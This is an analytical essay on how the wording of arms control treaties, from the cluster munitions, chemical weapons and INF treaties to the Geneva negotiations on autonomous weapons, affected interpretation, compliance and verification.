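The convention first defines the weapon broadly, as a conventional munition that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It then lists what the term does not mean. The most important exclusion, in the copy published by the Parliament of Australia, is for a munition that "has all of the following characteristics":

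- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each can detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The word "all" matters most, because a munition must meet all five criteria to be excluded. A manufacturer cannot qualify by fitting a better fuse to a weapon that still scatters hundreds of bomblets. An inspector can count and weigh the submunitions and look for the electronics, even if the maker's claims about reliability are false. The exclusion also states that its purpose is to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks of unexploded submunitions. A reader can cite that purpose against a manufacturer whose weapon meets the five criteria but still leaves many duds.

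One of the criteria in the Convention on Cluster Munitions treats a submunition's ability to pick out a target as a safeguard, because the alternative was a weapon that hit everything beneath it. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, for example, releases two submunitions that search the ground for armoured vehicles and fire at what they find. Drafters of a later treaty who see machine selection of targets as the danger would have to specify how the treaty deals with such shells.

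Meanwhile, CCW states worked on their own protocol, meant to bring in the large military powers that had stayed away from the 2008 convention. The United Nations' *Draft Protocol on cluster munitions* (2011) copied the five criteria almost word for word but added easier ways to qualify.

| | 2008 Convention | CCW draft of June 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of production | Makes no difference | Full ban only on munitions made before 1980 |
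| Safeguards against duds | Both electronic safeguards, together with the limits on number, weight and targeting | "At least one" safeguard is enough for munitions made since 1980 |
| Failure rate | No figure | A rate of no more than 1% takes the munition outside the protocol |
| Time to stop using banned munitions | None after the treaty takes effect for the state | Up to 12 years for those made since 1980 |

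The convention bans a shell made in 1995 that scatters 72 small grenades, each with a self-destruct fuse, because it fails the tests on number, weight and targeting. The draft protocol would have allowed the same shell permanently because of the fuse alone. Even without the fuse, a state could have kept using the shell for eight years after the protocol took effect, and for four more if it asked for an extension.

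The 1980 cut-off was precise, since the date of manufacture is a fact. But a campaigner quoted in IPS's *U.S. Leads Challenge to Ban on Cluster Munitions* (2011) said that armies had already destroyed most of the older weapons, and that recent attacks by Thailand, the United States, Georgia, Russia and others had used newer ones. If that was right, the strictest part of the draft dealt mainly with weapons already being phased out, though it would still have meant a real loss for a state with large stocks from the 1970s.

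The failure rate looked stricter than it was. The draft required it to hold "across the range of intended operational environments" but let each state decide what those were. About 300 submunitions that all exploded would be decent evidence of a rate below 1% under the conditions of the trial, but soft ground, trees or old age can change the result. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2011), a campaign network, therefore went a little too far when it argued that nobody could meaningfully test for 1%, so each state would make its own claims about what was legal. The campaigner who spoke to IPS said that weapons used in Lebanon had a promised failure rate of less than 1% but left between 15% and 30% unexploded. This is an advocate's figure, but even half of it would be at least seven times the promised rate.

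The draft also contained an early clause on human control. While a state was postponing compliance, it could use otherwise banned munitions only after approval by its "highest-ranking operational commander in the area of operations" or a political authority. The clause specified who had to approve the use but not what the commander had to know or consider, so a signature on a blanket authorisation might have been enough.

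### Why the 2011 draft failed

The chair of the negotiating committee revised the text during the review conference that November. Steve Goose, speaking for the campaigners, told the chair that an early revision was "minimal and marginal" and little better than the text before it (Goose 2011, *Statement on Chair's First Revised Draft CCW Protocol on Cluster Munitions*, Human Rights Watch).

The later changes tightened some parts of the text and loosened others. Under the United Nations' *Draft Protocol on Cluster Munitions* (2011) of 23 November, a state that postponed compliance could use banned munitions only with the commander's approval, and only to defend its territory or honour existing security agreements. States would also have had to report how they judged that one class of permitted munitions met the criteria. But the November text dropped the June draft's rule that parties "shall"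 use only munitions with the lowest possible failure rate consistent with military requirements. A similar sentence elsewhere used "should" and applied only to munitions that the protocol did not otherwise cover.

The revision also said that states "shall endeavour to ensure" that new submunitions with a self-destruct mechanism had a self-deactivating feature as well. Human Rights Watch (2011) objected that this was not an obligation. The wording does oblige states to try, so a state that never tried would breach it, but one that tried and decided the feature cost too much would not. Some governments hoped that a promise to raise standards later would make the draft compatible with the 2008 convention. Article 36's *Assessment of UK position in relation to draft Protocol VI* (2011), from a British campaign group, argued that such a clause was insufficient while the scope of the ban stayed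 the same.

At the conference, Ireland called the draft an acceptable basis for negotiation but expressed reservations about the long postponement and the 1980 date, according to the United Nations summary record. By the last day, more than 50 of the CCW's 114 parties had voiced opposition, the Arms Control Association reported, and the proposal failed. The consensus rule usually helps states that want weaker rules, but this time it allowed supporters of a stricter treaty to block the proposal.

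Campaigners tend to understate how hard it is to judge whether opponents were right to block the weaker CCW protocol on cluster munitions. Russia and Ukraine, which have both used cluster munitions in their war, belong to the CCW but not to the 2008 convention. A weak protocol might have restrained them a little if they had accepted it, but even if it had taken effect in 2013, a state could have postponed the main restrictions until 2025. The opponents also feared that a second treaty with laxer terms would make the weapons look respectable again, which can't be tested because the protocol was never adopted.

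Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) found no confirmed use by any party to the 2008 convention since states adopted it. Mines Action Canada (2026) also reports no confirmed production or transfer by a party, and says 42 parties have destroyed all their declared stocks, some 179 million submunitions. In the year to mid-2026, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of them parties, used cluster munitions. Someone also used them in Mali, which is a party, but investigators could not establish who.

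That record is close to perfect, but the wording explains only part of it. Most states that joined had already decided they could do without the weapon. The wording kept them from gradually returning to it, because no party can relabel a shell full of grenades as something else.

### Incendiary weapons and white phosphorus

The CCW's 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons still contains the word "primarily", which the Ottawa Convention removed from the definition of anti-personnel mines. The protocol covers munitions "primarily designed to set fire to objects or to cause burn injury" to people. It excludes munitions whose incendiary effects are incidental, such as illuminants, tracers, smoke and signalling systems.

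White phosphorus catches fire when it meets air and gives off thick white smoke. Armies use it to hide troops, to mark targets and sometimes to drive people out of cover. It can burn through skin to the bone, and a wound may reignite when a doctor removes the dressing. But a shell built to make smoke is not "primarily designed" to burn anyone, so under the usual military reading it falls outside the protocol even when a gunner fires it at people.

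American forces fired white phosphorus shells in Fallujah in 2004. The US State Department first said that the shells were only for illumination, but in November 2005 the Pentagon confirmed that US forces had used white phosphorus as an incendiary weapon against enemy fighters. Israel fired phosphorus shells over populated parts of Gaza in the war of 2008–09 and described them as smoke munitions. Neither case breached the protocol on incendiary weapons, because the United States had not yet joined it and Israel never has. If they had been bound by it, lawyers would have argued about the purpose of the shells, because the protocol's definition depends on purpose, even though the injuries were the same either way.

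Deleting "primarily" would not fix this text, because the exemption for smoke would remain. A definition based on effects, covering any munition capable of causing serious burns, would include white phosphorus. But it would also cover many ordinary explosives, and armies would object that smoke screens save lives, sometimes those of civilians. A narrower fix would keep the definition and restrict use, for example by prohibiting the firing of white phosphorus at people or over a town. Drafters defining an autonomous weapon also have to choose between defining it by its purpose and by its capabilities.

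The protocol's second weakness is that its rules depend on how an incendiary is delivered. It forbids attacks with air-delivered incendiaries on any military target inside a concentration of civilians. It allows the same attack by artillery if the target is clearly separated from the civilians and the attacker takes feasible precautions. Investigators have documented ground-launched incendiary rockets in the fighting in Ukraine, where both sides are parties to the protocol. To prove a breach, they have to show how near the civilians were and what precautions the gunners could have taken. The attacker would have much less room to dispute a breach if an aircraft had dropped the same incendiaries on the same town.

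A state can also narrow the rule for itself through a reservation. When the United States joined Protocol III on incendiary weapons in 2009, it reserved the right to use incendiaries against targets among civilians if it judged that they would cause fewer casualties than other weapons. This exception may be sensible for burning a store of nerve agent, but it lets the attacker decide when it applies.

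### Blinding lasers

The parties adopted the protocol on blinding laser weapons by consensus on 13 October 1995, according to the United Nations record of the conference. It prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". Under the last seven words, a laser with five functions is illegal if blinding people is one of them, even if its owner says the other four matter more. CCW negotiators had this better formula available for the mines protocol seven months later, in 1996, but they used "primarily", which leaves room for that argument.

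The rest of the text is just as exact. It defines permanent blindness as an irreversible loss of vision that leaves a person worse than 20/200, measured using both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to read what a person with normal sight reads at 200 feet. The ban protects only the naked eye and eyes with ordinary glasses or contact lenses.

The ban is therefore narrow. Lasers that dazzle a driver for ten minutes or destroy a camera are legal. The definition also excludes a weapon designed to injure a soldier looking through binoculars, and would exclude one that reliably destroyed a single eye. The ban does not cover incidental blinding from the legitimate use of a laser, such as a rangefinder, though parties must take feasible precautions to avoid it. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from China's base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to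 two American pilots, which China denied. Even if the complaint was accurate, temporary injuries would not have shown that the laser was a prohibited weapon.

Within those limits, the ban has largely held. No state is confirmed to have used a prohibited blinding laser in battle since 1995, and the protocol has more than a hundred parties.

The ban on blinding lasers may have held because the weapons had little military value, rather than because of its wording. Hardly any army had fielded them when the talks took place, so the ban did not take away anything troops relied on. The United States cancelled a portable laser programme in the same month the conference adopted the protocol. Rifles can already disable soldiers, and dazzlers and anti-sensor lasers meet most of the remaining needs without violating the protocol. If so, a vaguer ban might have held just as well.

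The two explanations are hard to separate, because the precise wording helped limit what armies had to give up. Armies depend on laser rangefinders and target designators, and a loose ban on "lasers that may harm eyesight" would have threatened both. With the exact wording, armies knew they could keep these tools, which made agreement easier. The cluster munitions convention suggests that precise wording can also hold for weapons that armies value, but only among states willing to sign. The laser case does not show that precision alone would restrain a government that badly wanted the weapon. The comparison is also discouraging in one respect for autonomous weapons, since armies already rely on radar-hunting munitions.

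### The withdrawals since 2025

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It then joined Estonia and Latvia in withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention on mines. All three had deposited their notices of withdrawal by the time Human Rights Watch published *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), and Finland and Poland followed. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Lebanon joined in the meantime, so the Ottawa Convention's membership fell from 166 to 162.

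None of the five states complained that the treaty's text was unclear. *Legality and Reality* (2026), from the Estonian defence institute ICDS, traces their withdrawal to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They had promised not to use anti-personnel mines, while Russia, which never joined the treaty, was laying them in large numbers in Ukraine.

The Ottawa Convention's exact wording may even have made withdrawal more likely. A government that wants mines on its border cannot credibly claim that the convention allows them, so it has to withdraw or break the rule openly. If the convention had required only "appropriate restraint" in the use of mines, all five states that withdrew could have stayed, laid their minefields and claimed to comply. The convention would have kept more members but constrained them less. Withdrawal at least requires a public decision and gives other states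 a warning.

Under the Ottawa Convention's exit clause, a withdrawal takes effect after six months, unless the state is then at war, in which case it remains bound until the war ends. The clause did not delay withdrawal by countries that feared a war but were not yet in one. Ukraine, already at war, could not get out by giving notice and declared a suspension instead.

The five remain parties to the CCW's 1996 protocol, so its rules on fencing, the eight grams of iron and the 120-day limit still bind them. This weaker treaty now matters more to civilians in eastern Poland than it did when the total ban applied there, and so do the gaps left by "primarily" and "to the extent feasible".

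A protocol on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure if one side in a tense region accepted it and the other did not. Under the CCW, a state can leave any protocol on one year's notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the year ends, it stays bound until that conflict is over.

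## Wording disputes in chemical, biological, nuclear and missile treaties

An inspector can identify a cluster munition by opening it, but can't tell from a tank of chlorine whether its owner plans to purify drinking water or gas a town. States therefore based the chemical and biological weapons treaties on intended use, while the treaties on nuclear tests and missiles rely more on physical facts, such as an explosion or a missile's range. Both approaches have led to long disputes over what the words meant or what a government had done.

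### Chemical weapons and the police

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion, and it covers even substances that nobody has invented yet. The types and quantities of a chemical must also fit its stated purpose, which inspectors can check. For example, a hospital can justify holding a few grams of a strong anaesthetic more easily than a few tonnes.

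The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals to be used for "law enforcement including domestic riot control". It defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as chemicals whose effects wear off soon after exposure, but it does not define law enforcement. Some governments thought the phrase allowed police to use only riot control agents against people. Others pointed to the word "including", which suggests that police may use chemicals for other tasks.

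In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped an aerosol into the building, waited for the people inside to lose consciousness, and stormed it. The operation left 129 hostages dead, according to a US State Department statement quoted by Lokmat Times. Russia's health minister said the aerosol was based on fentanyl, an opioid painkiller, but did not identify it further.

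Russia had a plausible case that this was law enforcement, since its forces were dealing with armed criminals on Russian soil and an ordinary assault might have killed more people. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use the drug, although it faulted Russia for the chaotic evacuation and medical care. But the court was applying the right to life, and no body with authority over the Chemical Weapons Convention ruled on whether the convention allowed the aerosol.

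The parties took 19 years to answer that question, partly because they lacked a good name for the drugs. Diplomats first called them "incapacitants". According to CBW Events, which reports on the meetings, Australia suggested in 2014 that this word was limiting the debate and proposed "CNS-acting chemicals", meaning drugs that act on the central nervous system. "Incapacitant" implies that the drug will only incapacitate, and the deaths in Moscow had cast doubt on that. The newer term describes where the drug acts, which a pharmacologist can establish.

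In December 2021 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 85 to 10 to rule out law enforcement use of aerosolised drugs that act on the central nervous system. The decision, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, 2021), relies on scientists' advice that these drugs can have a very low safety margin as aerosols, because they spread unevenly, people react to them differently, and police need them to work fast.

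Police may still use tear gas after the vote, and the decision does not cover drugs delivered by dart or injection, so the State Department overstated the result when it said that the vote effectively ended the law enforcement exemption. The decision also rests expressly on the current state of science and asks the scientists to keep the subject under review. A government could later argue that a safer drug had changed the science on which the decision was based.

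Russia voted against the decision. TASS reported that its envoy complained that the decision contradicted the convention and did not specify which chemicals it banned, when about 10,000 such substances were in use in farming, medicine and elsewhere. A list would be easier for a police chemist to follow, but it would also invite chemists to alter a molecule slightly and claim that the new drug was legal, which the general purpose criterion was meant to prevent. Russia's vote matters more than its complaint about the list, because a decision that ten parties openly reject carries less weight as a guide to the treaty's meaning.

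One more sentence in the 1993 convention, limiting police to riot control agents, would have settled the meaning in advance. States that execute prisoners by injection would have wanted an exception, which may help explain why the text stayed general. Such a limit probably would not have stopped Russia with 800 lives at stake, but it would have made the breach clear. The convention's voting rules did eventually help. Its parties can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, so ten objectors could not block the decision, as a single objector could have done in the CCW.

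### Biological weapons and the missing inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar test but no inspectors. It bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention, joined it, and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly made medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments could not insist on seeing the site. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

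Better wording in the Biological Weapons Convention would have made little difference to the Soviet anthrax programme. Nobody could honestly have justified producing anthrax for bombs as vaccine research, and the Soviet government hid the programme rather than try. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The wording of the Biological Weapons Convention does matter for research into defences. In the late 1990s the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how well it worked. The agency considered this defensive, but some officials doubted that the convention allowed it, because a separate clause bans weapons designed to deliver germs and makes no exception for protective purposes. A clearer text could have required states to declare such projects. Numerical limits on germs would help less than they do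 with chemicals, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from one vial within days.

States began negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention on declarations and visits in 1995. By 2001 the chair had drafted a text of about 200 pages. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that visits would expose biodefence work and company secrets without catching determined cheats. The objection was partly valid, since a weapons laboratory can clean its equipment before visitors arrive. But the negotiations then collapsed, leaving the parties without even the imperfect system in the draft.

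Members of the Biological Weapons Convention did not return to verification in earnest until 2022, when a review conference created a working group. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reported that the conference's president, Leonardo Bencini, told the group's ninth session in August 2026 that this had ended a "21-year-old deadlock". He also warned that the whole process could implode if the group failed to agree. By then, the secretariat had marked 93.5% of the draft report in green (agreed) or yellow. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the American foundation NTI, found delegations still deeply divided over controls on the transfer of biological materials.

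The group's last five days of talks begin on 7 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention*. Even if the talks succeed, inspections would not start soon, because the nearly complete passage on verification only lists topics that future discussions might cover.

Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty found that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining it, so inspections do not guarantee compliance either. But the inspectors could publish evidence that Syria had to answer, whereas bad meat remained the official explanation for the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk for 13 years.

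### Nuclear tests and "zero yield"

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The words "any other" make the ban apply whatever purpose a state claims. Engineers once hoped to dig canals with nuclear blasts, and a state could have used such a project to learn a good deal about weapons. China wanted the treaty to allow peaceful explosions, according to the US government's commentary on the treaty, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*. It settled for a clause under which a review conference may consider allowing them by consensus.

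The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The American negotiators decided at the outset that a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. The nuclear powers had each wanted a different allowance for very small tests until the United States backed a "zero yield" ban in 1995. When President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate, the State Department's accompanying report described it as covering every nuclear explosion "however small" (US Senate, *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, 1997).

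On the American reading, "zero yield" still allows some release of nuclear energy. The American commentary counts reactors, laser fusion and subcritical experiments as legal. In a subcritical experiment, ordinary explosives compress a little plutonium, some atoms split, and the chain reaction dies out. The ban begins, on this reading, where the chain reaction becomes supercritical and grows by itself, even if it releases less energy than the explosives around it. The treaty's text does not contain that threshold.

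In 2019 the head of the Pentagon's main intelligence agency accused Russia of running tests that "created nuclear yield", according to RFE/RL's *What Trump's Threat Means For Global Nuclear Testing*. Russia denies it. A government that ran such a test could also argue that nothing had exploded, and opponents would have to answer from the negotiating history because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does not define a nuclear explosion.

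The American charge against China, set out in February 2026, led to a dispute about facts rather than wording, because China denies that the test took place. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, describe the claim that China set off a nuclear device at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020, inside a large underground chamber that muffled the shock. According to SpaceWar, American officials estimated the yield at ten tonnes of TNT, which would be an explosion by any definition.

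The treaty's monitoring network recorded two very small tremors that day, 12 seconds apart. The network can confidently identify the cause of events equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more, but these were far smaller. Inspectors could look for evidence on the ground, but the treaty does not allow inspections until it enters into force. That requires ratification by 44 named states, nine of which have not ratified it or, in Russia's case, have withdrawn their ratification. The organisation's inspectors are practising in the meantime, and about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a field exercise in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

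In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear testing to resume on an "equal basis" with Russia and China, and an American official later said that those two countries had set the standard. A suspicion about their testing that nobody can confirm or refute is now a possible reason for the United States to test.

Defining criticality would narrow the dispute with Russia, but it would not help other states detect a muffled explosion in China, which requires instruments close to the test site. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons testing*, from the Deep Cuts group of arms control experts, recommends that the three powers open their test sites to one another and discuss the zero-yield standard. Kimball (2025) of the Arms Control Association also proposes technical talks on very small tests. These steps could be taken before the treaty enters into force, but only with the consent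 of the governments under suspicion.

### Missile defences and "other physical principles"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited US and Soviet defences against each other's long-range missiles. It banned developing, testing or deploying such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. It defined a defence system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. An accompanying agreed statement said that if systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, were created in the future, limits on them "would be subject to discussion".

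In 1983 President Reagan launched a programme to develop missile defences, some of them in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the development and testing of systems based on other physical principles, such as lasers. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the treaty's definition of a missile defence system covered only the three components in use in 1972. If the definition had already covered lasers, he reasoned, nobody would have needed a separate statement about them.

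On the traditional reading, "currently" meant that the list was only illustrative, so the treaty covered any system that countered strategic missiles. The statement still had a purpose, because the treaty allowed some defences at fixed sites on land, where a state might otherwise have replaced its permitted interceptors with lasers. On this reading, testing a laser in space remained illegal.

Sofaer's reading was grammatically arguable, but it would have turned a statement meant to tighten the treaty into permission for the most ambitious weapons. Allies and members of Congress objected, and within days Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the broad reading was legally justified but that the programme would keep to the narrow one. In 1987 Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the record of what officials had told the Senate in 1972 and concluded that they had presented the narrow reading.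 Congress then refused to pay for tests that went beyond it. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

Two small changes to the text would have removed most of Sofaer's argument. The definition could have covered any system that counters strategic missiles, "whatever its technology", and the agreed statement could have said that it did not permit anything the treaty banned. The treaty's joint commission could not settle the matter because it needed both governments to agree. In practice, the legislature held the administration to the earlier meaning. It had a good archive and control of the budget, and few countries' parliaments have both.

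### One Russian missile and a 500-kilometre limit

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 left much less to interpretation. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. It defined a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance the missile could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each had inspectors on the other's territory to check compliance.

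In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia agreed that the missile existed and that the treaty limit was 500 kilometres, but said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers the missile's launch tube and a diagram. The Americans did not attend, arguing that a static display could not show how far the missile flew.

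American intelligence officials said Russia had concealed the breach by splitting its tests between two kinds of launcher. So that navies could test their missiles conveniently, the treaty let states test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if they did not intend it for use from the ground. According to the officials, Russia flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew it a shorter distance from a mobile one, so each test could look lawful by itself. If they were right, Russia had used the one provision of this otherwise precise treaty that depended on a state's intentions.

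Russia made its own accusations, mainly that American missile defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles. The United States suspended its participation in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. Six years later, in October 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and Reuters reported a flight of more than 1,200 kilometres. If accurate, these reports support the American accusation about the missile.

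Closing the INF Treaty's exception for fixed launchers would have made any long test flight from land a breach, at some inconvenience to navies. The larger gap was in verification. Inspections had ended in 2001, as planned, because the old missiles were gone, and no party had kept a right to examine a new missile, measure its fuel tank or watch it fly.

### Comparing these treaties with human control

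Even where the parties ended in deadlock, outsiders had something physical to look for. A treaty on human control would give them less.

| Treaty | What outsiders can examine | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Stocks, factories, residues in soil or blood | Why a state keeps a permitted chemical |
| Biological weapons | Laboratories, cultures, outbreaks | Whether a vaccine laboratory also works on weapons |
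| Nuclear tests | Tremors, radioactive gases, the test site | Very small or muffled explosions |
| Missile defences | Radars, launchers, flight tests | Work inside laboratories |
| INF missiles | Missiles, launchers, flight tests | The range of a missile that outsiders have not measured |
| Human control of weapons | The crater, the wreckage, captured weapons | What the commander knew, decided and could still change |

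The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer also argue against copying earlier campaigns. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) compares the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against landmines and blinding lasers. Sauer is sympathetic to the campaign against autonomous weapons and belongs to one of its founding organisations. He and Rosert argue that autonomy is a function, not a category of weapon. Engineers can add it to almost any weapon, in varying degrees, and it may change from one task to the next. An autonomous weapon may look just like a remotely controlled one, and it causes no characteristic injury, whereas lost limbs and blindness helped the earlier campaigns make their case.

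Rosert and Sauer also think the campaign relied too heavily on the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians. They point out in a companion article, *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, that this argument makes the weapons acceptable once machines can tell the difference. They would put human dignity first and replace the call for a ban with a positive duty to keep weapons under human control.

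In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer gives drafters stronger advice on wording than on dignity. A duty of human control spares them from sorting every weapon into permitted and forbidden types, and it can apply to a radar-hunting munition that never aims at a person. The dignity argument is much less relevant to such a munition, and it gives a commander no guidance on what to do before launching one. But a duty to act is harder to police than a ban on an object, because finding an autonomous drone in a hangar does not show how anyone will use it. Sauer calls writing such a duty into law very challenging but feasible.

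The Chemical Weapons Convention weakens the contrast between autonomous weapons and earlier weapons. Chlorine, like autonomy, is not a category of weapon, and tear gas is legal for police but illegal as a method of warfare. The treaty regulates both by purpose and use. This is workable because the treaty also tests types and quantities, which inspectors can check without having to determine intent. A "human control" requirement would need a similar additional test, such as recorded limits on area and time.

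CCW states also faced this choice in the talks on blinding lasers. Rosert and Sauer recount that France and Germany wanted to ban blinding as a method of warfare, while Britain and the United States wanted to ban only weapons designed to blind. States adopted the narrower approach, so the CCW's one outright weapons ban offers no model for regulating conduct.

Rosert and Sauer's comparison cannot show that the nature of the weapons explains the campaign's slow progress, because other circumstances also differed. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* attributes part of the delay to the pandemic. It also notes that the campaigns on mines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed attempt, while the autonomous weapons campaign stayed for two conference cycles. Support has also grown well beyond the 30 states that Rosert and Sauer counted as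 backing a ban in 2020, which they considered too few.

More support would not make human control easier to verify. The INF Treaty's inspectors could count missiles and later confirm that they were gone. But a change of settings might let a drone that had attacked under a pilot's control choose its own targets, and an inspector who opened it would find the same hardware in either case.

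## Defining which weapons are covered

A treaty has to state what makes a weapon autonomous, since the hardware may not show it. The definition determines which weapons the treaty's duties apply to, though it bans nothing by itself. Even a precisely worded duty of human control does not apply to a weapon outside the definition. On 31 August 2026, with five days left to finish three years of work, the experts in Geneva spent most of their time on the paragraph defining these weapons, according to United Nations transcripts.

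### Wide and narrow definitions

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons covers any weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. Radar-hunting munitions meet this definition, as do the automatic guns that navies have used since about 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. Sari (2026), a law professor at Exeter, notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, which implies that approval by another computer would not count as intervention.

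The Pentagon could adopt such a wide definition because weapons that meet it are not banned. Senior officials must review these projects, and the directive exempts several familiar kinds of weapon from that review.

A 2011 British military doctrine note defined autonomy far more narrowly. An autonomous system had to understand "higher level intent and direction" and choose its own course of action from that understanding. No weapon of the time could do this, so Britain could promise not to acquire autonomous weapons without giving up anything it owned. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition for differing from those of other governments. Software that acts on general written instructions is now common, so some new weapons might meet the British definition while the simpler radar-hunting weapon still would not.

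In a 2018 paper, China listed five characteristics of these weapons:

- They carry a lethal payload.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions and targets.
- They learn, and expand their own abilities beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be covered, almost nothing qualifies, and few commanders would want a weapon that did. In 2022 China used much the same list to describe only the autonomous weapons it considered unacceptable. The list makes more sense as the basis of a ban than as a definition of all autonomous weapons, but such a ban would still not cover an unstoppable, indiscriminate weapon that does not learn.

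The United States, Britain and China all departed from their older wording in August 2026. The United States accepted "identify" as a third verb and asked for a reference to lethal force, although its own directive also covers non-lethal force. Britain accepted the draft's functional description as a basis and argued only about details. China stayed closest to its earlier position, seeking to cover only systems designed mainly to kill people and to exclude long-established weapons that treaties already regulate. Britain and China welcomed the final report a week later, according to the United Nations transcript, but joining that consensus does not require either to change its national definition.

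### What a weapon can do, or what its maker intended

Israel wanted the Geneva text to cover systems "designed to" attack on their own, instead of systems that "can" do so, as the draft said. It argued that a weapon's design shows its intended use, which matters in any legal review, and that CCW protocols already define weapons this way. India said the trouble with the incendiary weapons protocol came from the phrase "primarily designed", and that "designed to" without "primarily" is a different test.

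India is right about the adverb, but an investigator would have to check the designer's files under either phrase. Norway objected that design intent is hard to prove, and that engineers build most weapons to produce a physical effect, which users then apply to various purposes. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, cited the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun of the Second World War, which soldiers found extremely effective against tanks.

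China worried that a test of capability could cover systems whose main job is to mark or light up targets, because they might kill somebody in extreme circumstances. It therefore proposed limiting the definition to systems designed primarily to cause death to persons, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. That would have excluded the radar-hunting munition, because its maker built it to destroy radars, even though it would also kill the people operating them. Covering a few target markers by mistake seems a much smaller problem than excluding that munition, particularly if the treaty's duties vary with the danger.

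During the afternoon the chair proposed a new version that dropped the word "can" and said the components of a weapon "operate together to" identify, select and engage a target. India liked it as a compromise between "can" and "designed to". Ireland objected that "to" might still refer to the designer's intention. Britain, Pakistan, Russia and the United States also wanted "can" back, and by Friday the text read "is capable of".

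Defining weapons by capability has its own weakness when that capability depends on software. An army could say that a drone in its hangar cannot choose targets, even if it could load an autonomous targeting mode in an hour. A treaty could address this by covering systems that can choose targets either as they stand or after any change their users can make without rebuilding them.

### Which tasks the machine must perform

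In the Geneva drafts, the chair's text of May 2025 covered systems that "select and engage" targets, and the December version restored an earlier third verb, "identify", as the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) recounts.

If a weapon must perform every task listed in a definition, adding a verb narrows the definition. How far "identify" narrows it depends on what the word means. Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, reported that some delegates used it to mean recognising an object on the battlefield that matches a target profile, while others used it to mean developing the profile. The radar-hunting munition identifies targets in the first sense, but it cannot write its own library of signals, so the second sense would exclude it and nearly every other weapon now in use.

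To prevent this, the December text published by the GGE on LAWS added a clause that kept a system within the characterization even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers doubted the clause was enough.

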